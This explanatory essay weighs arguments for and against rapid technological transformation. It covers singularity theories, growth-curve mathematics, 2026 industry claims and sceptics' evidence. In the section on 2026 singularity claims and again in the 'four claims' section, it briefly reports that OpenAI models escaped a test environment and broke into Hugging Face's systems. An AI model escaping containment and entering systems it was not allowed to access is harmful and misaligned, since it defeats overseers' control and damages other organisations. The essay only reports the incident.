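# Will Technology Soon Transform the World? Arguments For and Against Accelerationist Expectations

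## What do people who expect rapid transformation predict?

Accelerationist expectation is the forecast that technology, especially artificial intelligence (AI), will transform society within years or a few decades, far faster than in the past. Some people who hold it expect an economy that doubles every few years. Others expect a singularity, a point at which technological change becomes so fast that nobody can foresee life beyond it, though they disagree about what would cause it. The idea is more than a century old, and for most of that time its small following consisted of a historian, a few mathematicians, and some inventors and science-fiction writers. In the 2020s the heads of the largest AI companies adopted it. Sceptics, who doubt that the change will be as fast or as large, range from philosophers who doubt that a machine can be intelligent at all to economists who accept nearly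 all the claims about the machines except those about their effect on growth.

### Forecast and wish

Accelerationist expectation is a belief about what will happen. People often confuse it with a wish, because "accelerationist" also describes people who want technology to advance faster, whatever they predict. The best-known group of such advocates is the effective accelerationism movement, or e/acc.

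Many who expect rapid change fear it. In May 2023 Geoffrey Hinton, whose research on neural networks helped start the current AI boom, signed a public statement warning that AI could lead to human extinction. Someone who expected AI progress to stall would not sign such a statement. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, predicts economic growth several times faster than today's, but in ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026) he also asks for a law that would let the government block the release of unsafe systems. Shivam, in *AI singularity explained*, reports that in July 2026 more than 1,100 researchers at the leading AI companies asked governments to prepare ways of slowing AI development, in case automated research starts to compound faster than institutions can keep up. Conversely, someone may want faster technology because they find its progress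 disappointing.

In *Making AI Inevitable*, Fisher and Severini (2025) argue that whether AI will transform society is a question that comes before whether the transformation will be good, and they complain that public debate tends to skip it. Their example is the reaction to the 2023 statement. Within two weeks, UN Secretary-General António Guterres was citing the warning as the view of "scientists and experts", as if experts all agreed that a transformation was coming and only had to decide how much to worry.

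### From Henry Adams to Ray Kurzweil

The American historian Henry Adams formulated a "law of acceleration" in 1904, using coal output to measure social progress. He estimated that world output had roughly doubled every ten years between 1840 and 1900 (the chapter is reprinted by Standard Ebooks). That is a 64-fold increase, or about 7 per cent a year. In 1909 he extended the law from energy to human thought, and according to Fisher and Severini he expected progress to resemble "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest.

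In 1958 the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam recalled discussing the ever-accelerating progress of technology with his colleague John von Neumann, a pioneer of computing. This progress seemed to von Neumann to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not continue as people knew them.

In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism for rapid transformation. He argued that if someone built a machine that surpassed every human at every intellectual task, it could design a better machine, because designing machines is itself an intellectual task. That machine could then design a better one still. Good called the result an intelligence explosion. His argument does not depend on a historical trend, whereas Adams's rests entirely on one.

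Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, combined the two ideas. In 1983 he said that a singularity was inevitable, and that the technical process behind it could not yet be predicted and was "not important". In a 1993 paper for NASA, he said three forces would drive it: steadily accelerating technology, an intelligence explosion, and competition, because the advantage of building a superhuman machine first would be too great for anyone to hold back. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030.

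The inventor Ray Kurzweil popularized the idea. His books of 1999, 2005 and 2024 rest on what he calls the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each technology levels off but its successors keep overall progress exponential. He expects machines to reach human-level intelligence by 2029 and human and machine intelligence to merge by 2045, an event he calls the singularity. He published both dates in 2005 and repeated them in 2024.

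### Three versions of the singularity

By the 2000s, the word "singularity" covered several ideas. Yudkowsky (2007), himself a theorist of the intelligence explosion, sorted them into three schools and gave each a core claim and a strong claim.

Advocates of accelerating change, chiefly Kurzweil, argue that technological advances speed up further advances. They therefore think people are wrong to expect the future to bring only about as much change as they have already lived through. The strong form of the claim is that progress follows smooth curves, usually exponential ones, so forecasters can date future inventions fairly precisely.

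Vinge's school is called the event horizon, after the boundary of a black hole, beyond which no outside observer can see. Its argument is that human brains have produced all technology so far, so once technology produces something smarter than a human brain, the future will differ in kind from anything people know. The strong version of this claim is that the future after that point is absolutely unpredictable. To know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, a person would have to play chess as well as Deep Blue. Predicting a superhuman mind's plans would likewise require being as smart as that mind.

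The idea of an intelligence explosion is associated with Good and Yudkowsky. Its core claim is that smarter minds can use their intelligence to make still smarter minds. The strong version claims that each improvement leads, on average, to more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement leads to an average of 0.9 others, the chain dies out after an average of ten improvements, but if the average is slightly above one, the chain can continue until it reaches a physical limit.

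Yudkowsky observed that the three core claims support one another but the strong claims conflict. Someone who extends Moore's law (the regular doubling of transistors on a chip) to 2099 assumes that the future is predictable after machines surpass people, which Vinge's school denies. They also assume that progress will keep its old pace once superhuman machines are doing the research, which contradicts the idea of an intelligence explosion. So it is a mistake to treat Kurzweil, Vinge and Good as predicting the same event.

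Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, looked for common ground and found that every careful account combined acceleration, superintelligence and a discontinuity in history. This description fits Vinge and Good better than it fits a smooth exponential, which has no discontinuity. Eden also cites the physicist Eric Chaisson, who accepts acceleration and even superintelligence but denies that the step would be more momentous than earlier ones in the evolution of complex systems. Eden separates two scenarios that are both called the singularity. In the first, which most writers dread, machines outstrip humanity. In the second, which most of its proponents look forward to, technology enhances human beings themselves. Kurzweil's predicted merger of humans and machines in 2045 belongs to the second scenario, so 2045 is not a forecast of when Good's machine will arrive.

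People also differ in how sure they are. Fisher and Severini call those who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists", and divide them into strong ones, who think the outcome is inevitable, and weak ones, who think it is probable. Vinge and Kurzweil are strong transformationalists, as is Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in 2021 described the coming future as "unstoppable". The philosopher Nick Bostrom is a weak one. He thinks it is probable, but not guaranteed, that present trends will continue and that superintelligence is feasible. Fisher and Severini suspect that the weak position relies on the strong one more than its supporters admit, because Bostrom took his dates from surveys of experts, and about two-thirds of the respondents came from conferences run by the surveyors. This sampling is a fair reason to distrust the dates, but it hardly shows that they are wrong.

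Sceptics divide in a similar way. Weak sceptics make their own long-range forecasts and predict slower change. Strong sceptics think nobody can usefully forecast technology that far ahead, which counts against confident predictions of slow change as much as against predictions of fast change.

### Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped growth

Much of the disagreement is about whether growth will be exponential, hyperbolic or S-shaped. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, so each doubling takes the same time. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rate rises, so each doubling takes less time than the last, and the curve reaches infinity at a finite date. An S-curve is nearly exponential at first, then slows and levels off at a limit.

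In the table below, all three curves start at 100 and initially grow by about 2 per cent a year, roughly the pace of a rich economy today. The exponential curve keeps growing at that rate. The hyperbolic curve's growth rate rises in proportion to its size, so it is growing at 4 per cent a year when it reaches 200. Its value after *t* years is 100 / (1 − 0.02*t*). The S-curve has a ceiling of 300, and its value after *t* years is 300 / (1 + 2e^(−0.03*t*)).

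| Year | Exponential | Hyperbolic | S-curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| 10 | 122 | 125 | 121 |
| 20 | 149 | 167 | 143 |
| 40 | 221 | 500 | 187 |
| 49 | 264 | 5,000 | 206 |
| 100 | 724 | none (infinite at year 50) | 273 |

After ten years the three curves are within four points of one another, so an observer with slightly inaccurate data could not tell which one the world was on. By year 40 they are easy to tell apart. This is why people can look at the same record of progress and disagree so much about what comes next.

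The hyperbolic curve doubles after 25 years, again after 12.5, again after 6.25, and so on. These intervals add up to 50 years, at which point the curve becomes infinite. No real quantity becomes infinite, so any hyperbolic trend in real data must break before a certain date, though the mathematics doesn't show what will break it.

Exponential growth has no such date. It never turns vertical, and its doubling time stays constant, so a quantity that doubles every 35 years at year 0 still doubles every 35 years at year 100. Writers on the singularity often say "exponential" when their argument requires hyperbolic growth. Adams's coal is an early example. Coal output that doubles every ten years becomes very large, but it would rise in a straight line to infinity only if the doubling time kept getting shorter. A forecaster can still predict a singularity from an exponential trend, but only by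 adding another assumption, such as a threshold at which machines match human beings.

### Growth rates and what they add up to

Many of the newer predictions are about the economy. *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* (Moll and Imas, 2026) collects several from people in the AI industry. Amodei has said that AI could push growth to about 10 to 15 per cent a year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in his essay *Situational Awareness* that the decade ahead could bring growth of 30 per cent a year or more. Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, advised people to start "pricing in economic doublings" for the 2030s, and Elon Musk endorsed the advice.

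Annual growth rates are hard to picture, so the economists Moll and Imas recommend first deciding how much richer the world will be in fifteen years, then working out the growth rate. An economy that grows at a rate *g* for *n* years multiplies by (1 + *g*) to the power *n*. Doubling in fifteen years takes only 4.7 per cent growth a year. A tenfold increase takes 16.6 per cent, and if that pace lasted another fifteen years, the economy would be a hundred times its present size.

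The same calculation can be used to compare the industry's predictions. Over fifteen years, annual growth of 2 per cent makes an economy about a third larger. Growth in Amodei's range makes it four to eight times its present size, and Aschenbrenner's 30 per cent makes it about fifty times its present size. An economy that doubled every year would grow to about 33,000 times its present size. Someone who predicts 30 per cent growth at some point in the next decade does not necessarily expect it to last fifteen years.

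Moll and Imas read Douglas's phrase "economic doublings" as a doubling every year, which is growth of 100 per cent, but his quoted words do not specify that. Two doublings over the 2030s would also fit, and would require growth of about 15 per cent a year, the top of Amodei's range. That is much lower than 100 per cent but still far outside the experience of any rich country. Economists tend to reserve the term "explosive growth" for rates about ten times those usual in today's richest economies, or roughly 20 to 30 per cent a year. Aschenbrenner's figure meets that definition, but Amodei's does not.

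In October 2026 Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, told finance officials in Bangkok that one of the company's models projected that US output would reach $44 trillion by 2030, against just over $30 trillion now. *AI rapidly improving, could vastly boost US GDP, Anthropic's Clark tells policymakers* (Report, 2026) gives the figure with the qualification "under certain conditions". That works out at growth of about 10 per cent a year, and Moll and Imas note that Anthropic's economic model reaches double-digit growth only in the scenario the company labels "extreme". They think 4 to 5 per cent is a more reasonable baseline for the next ten to fifteen years.

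Other predictions don't specify a unit of measurement. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, told an audience at the Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) that human-level AI could have ten times the impact of the Industrial Revolution and arrive ten times faster. His prediction conveys how much change he expects, but it would be difficult to say in 2040 whether he had been right.

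### "We are in the singularity"

In 2026 several industry leaders said that the singularity was close or had already begun. *DeepMind founder Demis Hassabis on what Google AI products say about ‘singularity’* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that Hassabis closed Google's developer conference on 19 May by saying humanity was "at the foothills of the singularity", a line he had debated with colleagues beforehand. On 22 July Musk wrote on X, "We are in the Singularity". Fortune (2026) quotes Altman as saying "This is the moment" in a podcast released three days later, in which he made much the same claim as Musk.

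Altman's remark drew attention partly because OpenAI had disclosed only days earlier that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to The Indian Express' *Sam Altman says humanity already in the singularity, warns of AI authoritarianism*, he described a single exponential curve with no one tipping point, so he was not claiming that a threshold had been crossed that month. He had already written in his June 2025 essay "The Gentle Singularity" that humanity was past the event horizon. Shivam points out that the same essay describes a "larval" form of self-improvement, which it distinguishes from an AI system that rewrites its own code without human help.

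In *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of the industry, objected that nobody was saying what "singularity" meant, and he tested the claim against several definitions. People have not merged with machines, as Kurzweil's version requires. Technology has not escaped human control, since people can still switch it off. As for Good's machine that surpasses everyone at everything, Marcus had earlier listed ten things that an AI as good as the best human should be able to do, and by his count current systems could do no more than two. His tests are open to dispute, and the count is his own, but his complaint about definitions is harder to answer because the statements he attacked rule out little. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, illustrates the confusion. In March he said that AI had in effect already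 reached human level, yet he appears among the sceptics in The Week's *Have we reached the AI singularity?*, dismissing talk of the singularity as "made up".

Several researchers applied the older definitions and agreed with Marcus. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, doubted that even Altman believed the threshold had been crossed, since Altman expected AI to do a significant fraction of OpenAI's research only by March 2028. An article from the University of Sydney argues that Vinge's singularity requires a system that improves itself, whereas a language model's internal settings are fixed by the time anyone uses it. This is true of a single model, but it does not fully answer Good's argument, because Good imagined a machine that designs its successor, which it could do without changing itself.

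Clark did say what he meant by the singularity. In his Bangkok lecture, which he published two days later in *Import AI 477* (Clark, 2026), he describes it as a future in which AI speeds up science and technology so much that people struggle to keep up. He argues that 2026 has brought convincing evidence that it has begun, citing AI's contributions to long-standing problems in mathematics, to the design of drugs and viruses, and to the running of laboratory equipment. So Marcus's complaint does not apply to him. But his definition is less demanding than the older ones. In NDTV's *AI Could Start Improving Itself By 2027* (2026), Clark expects full recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build their own successors, to become possible in 2027. If so, the singularity as he defines it began before the loop that Good described had closed. Clark's singularity is close to Yudkowsky's accelerating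 change, even though the lecture quotes Vinge and borrows the event horizon for its title.

### Four claims that people run together

Much of the confusion clears up once four claims are kept apart.

1. **AI will keep improving fast.** This is about what the systems can do, and researchers can check it with tests.
2. **AI will speed up its own development.** It comes in degrees, from programs that write code for human researchers to a closed loop with no people in it. The mild degree can be real while the closed loop remains a forecast.
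3. **AI will transform the economy quickly.** Here the machines are only part of the story. Firms have to adopt them, customers have to want what they produce, and slow steps elsewhere can hold everything up.
4. **A singularity will follow.** This is the largest of the claims and the least definite, since it changes with the version of the singularity that the speaker has in mind.

Some people accept only some of these predictions. Moll and Imas think an explosion in AI's capabilities is already happening, but consider double-digit economic growth in the next ten to fifteen years extremely unlikely. Chaisson accepts the prediction of superintelligence but not of a break in history.

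People also often use evidence for one claim to argue for another. Marcus points to companies that dismissed workers because of AI and then quietly hired people again. His point about the economy is fair, but the rehiring is weak evidence about how fast the systems are improving. The break-in at Hugging Face showed that AI agents could escape a test environment and get into another company's computers, but it has almost no bearing on whether the economy will grow by 3 per cent or by 30.

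## Do past trends in technology point to accelerating change?

Most forecasts of rapid change, though not Good's, begin with a trend. Kurzweil made the best-known attempt to turn such trends into a general law. The evidence is good for some parts of his law and poor for others.

### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as a continuation of biological evolution. He argues that in both, each stage produces the tools for making the next one. For example, engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's, so better computers speed up progress in computing.

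According to Kurzweil, each technology follows an S-curve because engineers eventually exhaust the method behind it. He calls this kind of method a paradigm, and his standard example is the shrinking of transistors on a flat chip. When a paradigm nears its limit, people have a strong incentive to look for another, and the new one starts its own S-curve. In Edge's *One Half an Argument*, he describes the result as a "cascade" of S-curves that together trace a continuing exponential.

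He then adds a second feedback. As a technology becomes more useful for its price, people spend more on developing it, so the growth rate itself rises. He calls this double exponential growth, and gives a small model of it. Let *V* be the computing power a dollar buys and *W* the stock of knowledge about building computers. Suppose *V* is proportional to *W*, and *W* grows at a speed proportional to *V*. Then *W* grows at a speed proportional to itself, which is ordinary exponential growth. Now let total spending on computing, *N*, also grow exponentially, and let knowledge accumulate in proportion to *N* times *V*. The percentage growth rate of *W* is then proportional to *N*, so it rises exponentially too. (The solution Kurzweil prints has the square of time in the exponent, which grows more slowly than a true double exponential, but his equations do lead to the faster curve.)

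Even a double exponential never reaches infinity at a finite date, unlike the hyperbolic curve. Kurzweil accepts this, and defines the singularity as a period in which growth rates stay finite but change looks infinitely fast to people who have not merged with machines.

The model's result depends on the assumption that new knowledge never becomes harder to find, but economists have found that research productivity is falling in many fields. If *W* instead grew at a rate proportional to the square root of *V*, then with constant spending, computing power would grow only with the square of time, and its percentage growth would fall every year.

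Kurzweil's most quoted figure is that the twenty-first century will bring roughly 20,000 years of progress at the rate of the year 2000. He assumes that the rate doubles every decade, and he applies each decade's final rate to the whole decade. The first decade then counts as 20 years of progress, the second as 40 and the tenth as 10,240, for a total of 20,460. If the rate doubled smoothly instead, the total would be about 14,800. A more serious problem is that Kurzweil measures progress by how quickly one paradigm replaces another, and there is no agreed way to count paradigms across all of technology.

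### Computing power per dollar

Progress in computing can be measured directly. In *The future of accelerating intelligence*, Kurzweil (2002) plots how many instructions per second $1,000 would buy, after inflation, for 49 well-known calculators and computers of the twentieth century. The hardware changed four times over this period, from electromechanical calculators to relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and finally integrated circuits. On a logarithmic scale, where each step up multiplies the value by ten, growth at a constant exponential rate appears as a straight line. Kurzweil's points curve upwards, which means that growth was speeding up. He estimates that computing power per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950 and every two years between 1950 and 1966, and was doubling every year by 2001.

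Kurzweil could have chosen his 49 famous machines to fit the curve. In an exchange on Edge with the computer scientist Jaron Lanier, he responded to this concern by asking whether anyone could name a calculator from around 1901 that offered better value than a machine from 2001. Nobody could, and choosing different machines would hardly change the curve's direction. Progress continued through four changes of hardware, which is his best evidence for the idea that a new technology arrives in time to replace the old one, but those are only four cases from one industry.

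Growth in computing performance per dollar has not kept accelerating. In a talk summarized by the Long Now Foundation (2005), Kurzweil said that everything to do with information technology was doubling every 12 to 15 months, with no slowing in overall progress. The formula he had fitted to the twentieth-century data implies a doubling time of about 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2020. *Trends in GPU Price-Performance* (Hobbhahn and Besiroglu, 2022) found that performance per dollar doubled about every two and a half years across 470 graphics processors released between 2006 and 2021. This figure covers one standard type of arithmetic, so it leaves out the gains that AI developers make by calculating less precisely. Even so, the growth it measures is exponential but much slower than Kurzweil's formula implies.

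### Moore's law in 2026

Moore's law concerns only the last of the five kinds of hardware. In 1965 Gordon Moore, later a co-founder of the chipmaker Intel, observed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year. In 1975 he revised the rate to every two years. For decades, transistors also switched faster as they shrank. This speedup largely ended in the mid-2000s, when faster switching began to produce more heat than designers could remove. They turned to chips that do many calculations at once.

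Kurzweil expected Moore's law to end by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps made of carbon nanotubes, to take over. Neither has quite happened. The Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC began volume production of its newest generation of chips, N2, in late 2025. TSMC says N2 fits about 15 per cent more transistors into a given area than the previous generation, whereas under Moore's law a new generation fitted about twice as many.

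Nvidia's published specifications show that the industry has made up part of the difference by joining pieces of silicon in one package. Nvidia's leading AI processor of 2020 had 54 billion transistors on one piece of silicon. The Rubin processor, which it announced in January 2026, has 336 billion on two large pieces, or about 168 billion each. The number of transistors per package has doubled every 2.3 years, close to Moore's pace, but the number per piece of silicon has taken nearly four years to double.

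Joining chips together fits Kurzweil's account of one method taking over from another. But each added chip costs money, whereas shrinking transistors used to make each transistor cheaper. The number of transistors per package can therefore keep rising while the economic benefit behind Moore's original law declines.

### Telling an S-curve from an exponential

The physicist and forecaster Theodore Modis thinks the whole cascade will level off. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen* (2012), he argues that natural growth follows a logistic curve, the simplest S-curve. The speed of growth on this curve depends both on how much growth has already happened and on how much remains. Early on, almost all the growth remains, so the curve is nearly exponential.

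When an S-curve has reached a fraction *p* of its ceiling, the exponential that matched its early growth is higher than the S-curve by a fraction *p* / (1 − *p*). The gap is only 11 per cent at 10 per cent of the ceiling, but 100 per cent at half the ceiling. Modis thinks most people would notice a gap of 15 per cent, which appears at about 13 per cent of the ceiling.

The table shows the performance of a technology that starts at 1 and at first doubles every two years. Performance has no limit in one column and a ceiling of 1,000 or 10,000 in the others.

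| Year | No ceiling | Ceiling of 10,000 | Ceiling of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 32 | 32 | 31 |
| 14 | 128 | 126 | 114 |
| 20 | 1,024 | 929 | 506 |
| 24 | 4,096 | 2,906 | 804 |
| 30 | 32,768 | 7,662 | 970 |

After ten years and five doublings, someone whose measurements are off by 5 per cent could not tell which of the three columns was right. The performance record alone cannot show where the ceiling is. Engineers sometimes know of a limit from other sources, for example that a transistor cannot be smaller than an atom, but nobody knows of such a limit for technology as a whole.

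Forecasters who expect a levelling off have the same difficulty, as Modis's own forecasts show. In 2012 he argued that the number of transistors on a chip would grow less than eightfold before it stopped. Nvidia's largest chip that year had 7.1 billion, and each half of its Rubin processor has about 24 times as many. He also declared the internet rush over and expected about a decade of slow growth. According to the International Telecommunication Union, the share of the world's people online instead rose from about 16 per cent in 2005 to 40 per cent in 2015 and roughly three-quarters in 2025. An S-curve he fitted to world population since 1900 flattened out during this century, but one he fitted to the past two thousand years reached a ceiling of 1.75 trillion people around the year 2700.

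Modis has a better argument against the cascade itself. A chain of small S-curves can add up to one large S-curve, which also levels off. In his model, each successive small curve lasts longer until the large curve is half complete, and then they get shorter. So when products replace one another faster and faster, which Kurzweil reads as acceleration, the technology behind them may be nearing its limits.

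Modis applied this test to Microsoft's Windows. Windows XP had lasted longest, and Vista and Windows 7 had shorter runs, so he concluded that the technology would be between 69 and 80 per cent exhausted by 2012. Microsoft then kept Windows 10 as its current version for six years, longer than XP. Although the test failed here, he is still right that nothing guarantees a chain of S-curves will stay exponential, but he has not found a dependable way to tell when it will stop being exponential.

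### Milestones since the Big Bang

Kurzweil's broadest claim is that change has been speeding up since long before there were people. His evidence is a chart of major turning points, including the first cells, the first mammals, agriculture, printing and the computer. The horizontal axis shows how long ago each happened, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next. Both scales are logarithmic, and the points fall close to a straight line that runs down towards the present.

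Modis had collected many of the dates for his own research. He gathered 302 events from fifteen lists and merged them into 28 milestones, starting with the Big Bang and ending with the internet and the sequencing of the human genome. He acknowledges weaknesses in his sources. One list had no dates, so he supplied them. Another consisted of his own guesses, and a third was a class assignment that a biology professor had posted online.

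Better dates would not fix the main problem, which is that a list of this kind tends to produce a straight line whatever happened in history. Modis's list dates the Renaissance to 539 years before 2000 and the Industrial Revolution to 223, a gap of 316 years, or 59 per cent of the time from the Renaissance to 2000. It dates multicellular life to a billion years ago and the Cambrian explosion, when most major animal groups appeared, to 430 million, a gap of 57 per cent. All 27 gaps in the list are between about 35 and 90 per cent of the time that remained until the present. When every gap is somewhere near half the remaining time, a chart with two logarithmic scales has to show something close to a straight line.

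People who list important events tend to space them more closely toward the present. Every listed event comes before the present, so the gap after any event can't be longer than the time from that event to today. People also know the recent past in more detail. Suppose equally important inventions had appeared at a steady rate of one a year for ten thousand years. A writer might remember three from the last ten years, three from the ninety years before that, three from the nine hundred before that, and three from the first nine thousand. A chart of these twelve inventions would roughly match Kurzweil's line, even though the rate of invention never changed.

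Modis himself raises this possibility in an afterthought, and adds that someone had recently told him to include Facebook. A writer in 1900 could have drawn a similar line pointing to 1900. In *The Singularity Is Always Near* (The Technium), the technology writer Kevin Kelly likewise argues that a singularity will always seem about to happen.

Still, few people doubt that life changed more between 1900 and 2000 than in any century of the Stone Age, but the chart cannot show how much the pace of change has risen or when a singularity would occur. In *The Singularity* (Washington Monthly, 2005), the blogger Kevin Drum extended the line and remarked that the singularity should already be imminent, forty years ahead of Kurzweil's date. Kurzweil replied in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’* (2006) that the extension is "utterly invalid" and that the chart's only purpose is to show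 that acceleration has occurred. He is right that the line cannot be extended, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot show future dates. His forecast therefore depends on the computing data.

Modis also tried to forecast from the milestones by assuming that all 28 were equally important and that each brought more change the sooner the next one followed. He then fitted two curves to the amounts of change. The exponential curve put the next milestones in 2009, 2015, 2018, 2020 and 2021, with a new one every six days by 2022 and infinite change less than a year later. The other curve, which rises and then falls like the growth rate of an S-curve, put them in 2033, 2078 and 2146. It fitted the data slightly better, though Modis calls that a weak argument.

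In a later update, *Forecasting the Growth of Complexity and Change*, Modis reports that the milestones due in 2008, 2015 and 2018 had not appeared. He was judging his own forecast, and someone else might have counted CRISPR gene editing or recent AI systems as milestones. Modis had also warned that the date of infinite change could be wrong by more than twenty years. The exponential he fitted has failed, since world-changing events have not occurred every six days, but 28 rough dates are not enough to determine the right curve.

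### How fast do other technologies improve?

Computing may be unusual in improving exponentially. A commenter on LessWrong's *Review of Kurzweil, The Singularity Is Near* suspected that without Moore's law and its effects, technological progress would look nothing like an exponential. But another comment cited agricultural yields, coal plants and solar power as technologies that have grown exponentially or logistically over long periods. Researchers have since tested the question on larger datasets.

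*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (Nagy et al., 2013) tests six formulas for forecasting costs, using cost and production data for 62 technologies, including chemicals, energy equipment and computer hardware. It applies each formula at various past dates and compares the forecasts with what happened. Wright's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles, gave the most accurate forecasts. A generalized Moore's law, under which cost falls by a fixed percentage each year, came close behind. The two are hard to tell apart because production usually grows exponentially. Errors grew with the length of the forecast, with the paper's measure, the square root of the error in logarithms, rising by about 2.5 per cent for each year ahead.

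The near-tie matters for long forecasts. If costs fall because time passes, the trend can continue whatever firms do, but if they fall because people make more of the product, progress slows once production stops growing.

*How Predictable Is Technological Progress?* (Farmer and Lafond, 2016) studied 53 technologies, excluding others that showed no significant improvement. It modeled cost as a random walk with a trend: each year, cost changes by an average percentage plus a random shock. In the simplest version of the resulting formula for forecast error, the variance of the error after *t* years is roughly proportional to *t* + *t*²/*m*, where *m* is the number of years of past data. The *t* term reflects accumulated shocks, and the *t*²/*m* term reflects possible errors in estimating the trend.

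For a technology with twenty years of data and yearly shocks that are typically about 15 per cent, a forecast ten years ahead will typically be off by a factor of about 1.8, and one twenty years ahead by a factor of about 2.6. When Farmer and Lafond tested their method on past data, the errors spread out much as their theory predicted. These trends are therefore useful for forecasting, provided the forecaster gives a range.

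*Technological Improvement Rate Predictions for All Technologies* (Singh, Triulzi and Magee, 2021) is the widest survey. It sorts nearly all US patents into 1,757 fields and estimates how fast each field was improving. The estimates range from about 2 per cent a year, for mechanical devices that remove hair and wrinkles, to more than 200 per cent, for certain systems of exchanging information online. More than 80 per cent of the fields improve by less than 25 per cent a year. Any single estimate is uncertain because the rates are inferred from the pattern of citations between patents, a method the team had checked against a much smaller set of technologies with measured rates.

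Moore's law, a doubling every two years, amounts to growth of 41 per cent a year, well inside the fastest fifth. Over fifty years, a technology that improves by 5 per cent a year becomes about 11 times better, while one that doubles every two years becomes about 33 million times better. Anyone who uses computing as a model for medicine, housing or transport therefore needs a reason to expect those fields to start improving as fast as computing has.

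The studies support part of Kurzweil's law, in that steady exponential improvement is common and lasts long enough to be worth forecasting. But Kurzweil also claims that growth rates rise, and the formulas that forecast well in these studies use a constant rate. Constant exponential growth can still transform a society. Kurzweil points out that when the early internet grew from 10,000 to 20,000 computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared, whereas doubling from 10 million to 20 million changed the world. This can happen without acceleration if the effects become large once performance passes a certain level, but that level can't be determined from the growth curve.

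### The complexity brake

In October 2011, Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and computer scientist Mark Greaves challenged Kurzweil in the *Technology Review* article *The Singularity Isn't Near*. They pointed out that his law is a claim that past rates of progress will continue, not a law of physics. They also argued that fast hardware is of little use without software to match. AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn’t Near* lists the three routes they saw to software as capable as a person: understanding the brain scientifically, duplicating a brain, or building something equivalent from scratch. They thought none of these was likely to succeed by 2045.

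Their main reason was what they called the complexity brake. As The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011) quotes them, understanding the structure of the brain is "getting harder as we learn more", because closer study reveals more variation among neurons. Even a complete map of the brain would not be enough, they argued. Big Think's *Reaching the Singularity* reports their comparison with a bird, whose flight a programmer could not simulate from a full diagram of its anatomy without knowing how the parts work together.

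A week later, *Kurzweil responds* (Kurzweil, 2011) complained that Allen had apparently not read the book he was attacking. Kurzweil wrote that many scientific laws describe the combined result of countless unpredictable events, as the laws of thermodynamics do for the molecules of a gas. On software, he cited a US government advisory report on computing, which gave the example of a planning problem that could be solved about 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of roughly 1,000, and better algorithms for a factor of roughly 43,000.

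The software example is good evidence that rapid improvement isn't limited to hardware, but it covers only one kind of problem, so it is little evidence about software in general. The comparison with a gas is weaker. Thermodynamics is reliable because of the immense number of molecules in a gas, and computing hardware has gone through only five paradigms.

Kurzweil also argued that the brain is simpler than it looks, as he had in his 2006 reply to Kelly. The genome contains the brain's design and compresses to only 30 to 100 million bytes, he reasoned, so the design must be about a billion times simpler than the finished brain. But a short set of instructions can be very hard to understand. Biologists cannot tell from the genome's size what its parts do in a growing embryo.

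So far, Allen and Greaves have been closer to right about the brain than Kurzweil. In 2006 Kurzweil expected scientists to work out the principles of the brain's several hundred regions within about twenty years. In 2024 neuroscientists published the first complete wiring diagram of an adult fruit fly's brain, which has about 140,000 neurons, compared with about 86 billion in a human brain. Meanwhile, AI developers made rapid progress by training large neural networks on text and other data, with little help from neuroscience. A field that slows down as it grows more complex therefore delays other technologies only if nobody finds a way around it.

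### Jet packs and domed cities

The psychologist Steven Pinker dismissed the idea in 2008 in the engineering magazine *IEEE Spectrum*. He wrote that being able to picture a future is no evidence that it is likely or even possible. As examples, he listed domed cities, jet-pack commuting, underwater cities, mile-high buildings and nuclear-powered cars, which futurists promised when he was a child and which never arrived. He added that sheer processing power is not "pixie dust" that solves every problem.

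This objection fails against the computing data, because a dollar really did buy more computation in 2000 than in 1950. It works much better against the predictions Kurzweil bases on the data. He reports that the key parts of many technologies were shrinking by a factor of about 5.6 in each dimension every decade, and he expects robots the size of blood cells to scan the brain from inside by 2030. The trend may be a guide to how small a component could be by then, but it is no reason to think that anyone will know how to make a robot that can steer through a capillary, read the surrounding neurons and leave the patient unharmed.

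Pinker's examples also count against the assumption that a successor always takes over. Passenger aircraft became much faster until the Boeing 707 entered regular service in 1958, and most airliners today cruise at about the same speed. Engineers built a successor, Concorde, which flew at twice the speed of sound from 1976. But it was expensive to run and too loud to fly supersonically over most land, and the airlines retired it in 2003 without a replacement.

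## Has innovation been slowing down instead?

Some economists think progress has been slowing for half a century, and they often point out that airliners cruise no faster than they did in 1958. If they are right, forecasts of rapid change go against the current trend. Their case is mostly about productivity and the rising cost of research. The best-publicized evidence, a study of how scientists cite one another, is also the most disputed.

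### The century after 1870

The economist Robert Gordon argues in *The Rise and Fall of American Growth* (2016) that the hundred years from 1870 to 1970 changed American life more than any other century, and that nothing comparable has followed. In 1870 few households had running water, and none had electric light or a telephone. People hauled water and fuel into the house and waste out of it, and no one travelled faster than a train. By 1970 almost none of this was still true, and jets crossed the Atlantic in a few hours. Many of these changes could happen only once. A family that has replaced an outdoor privy with a flush toilet gains much less from a better toilet.

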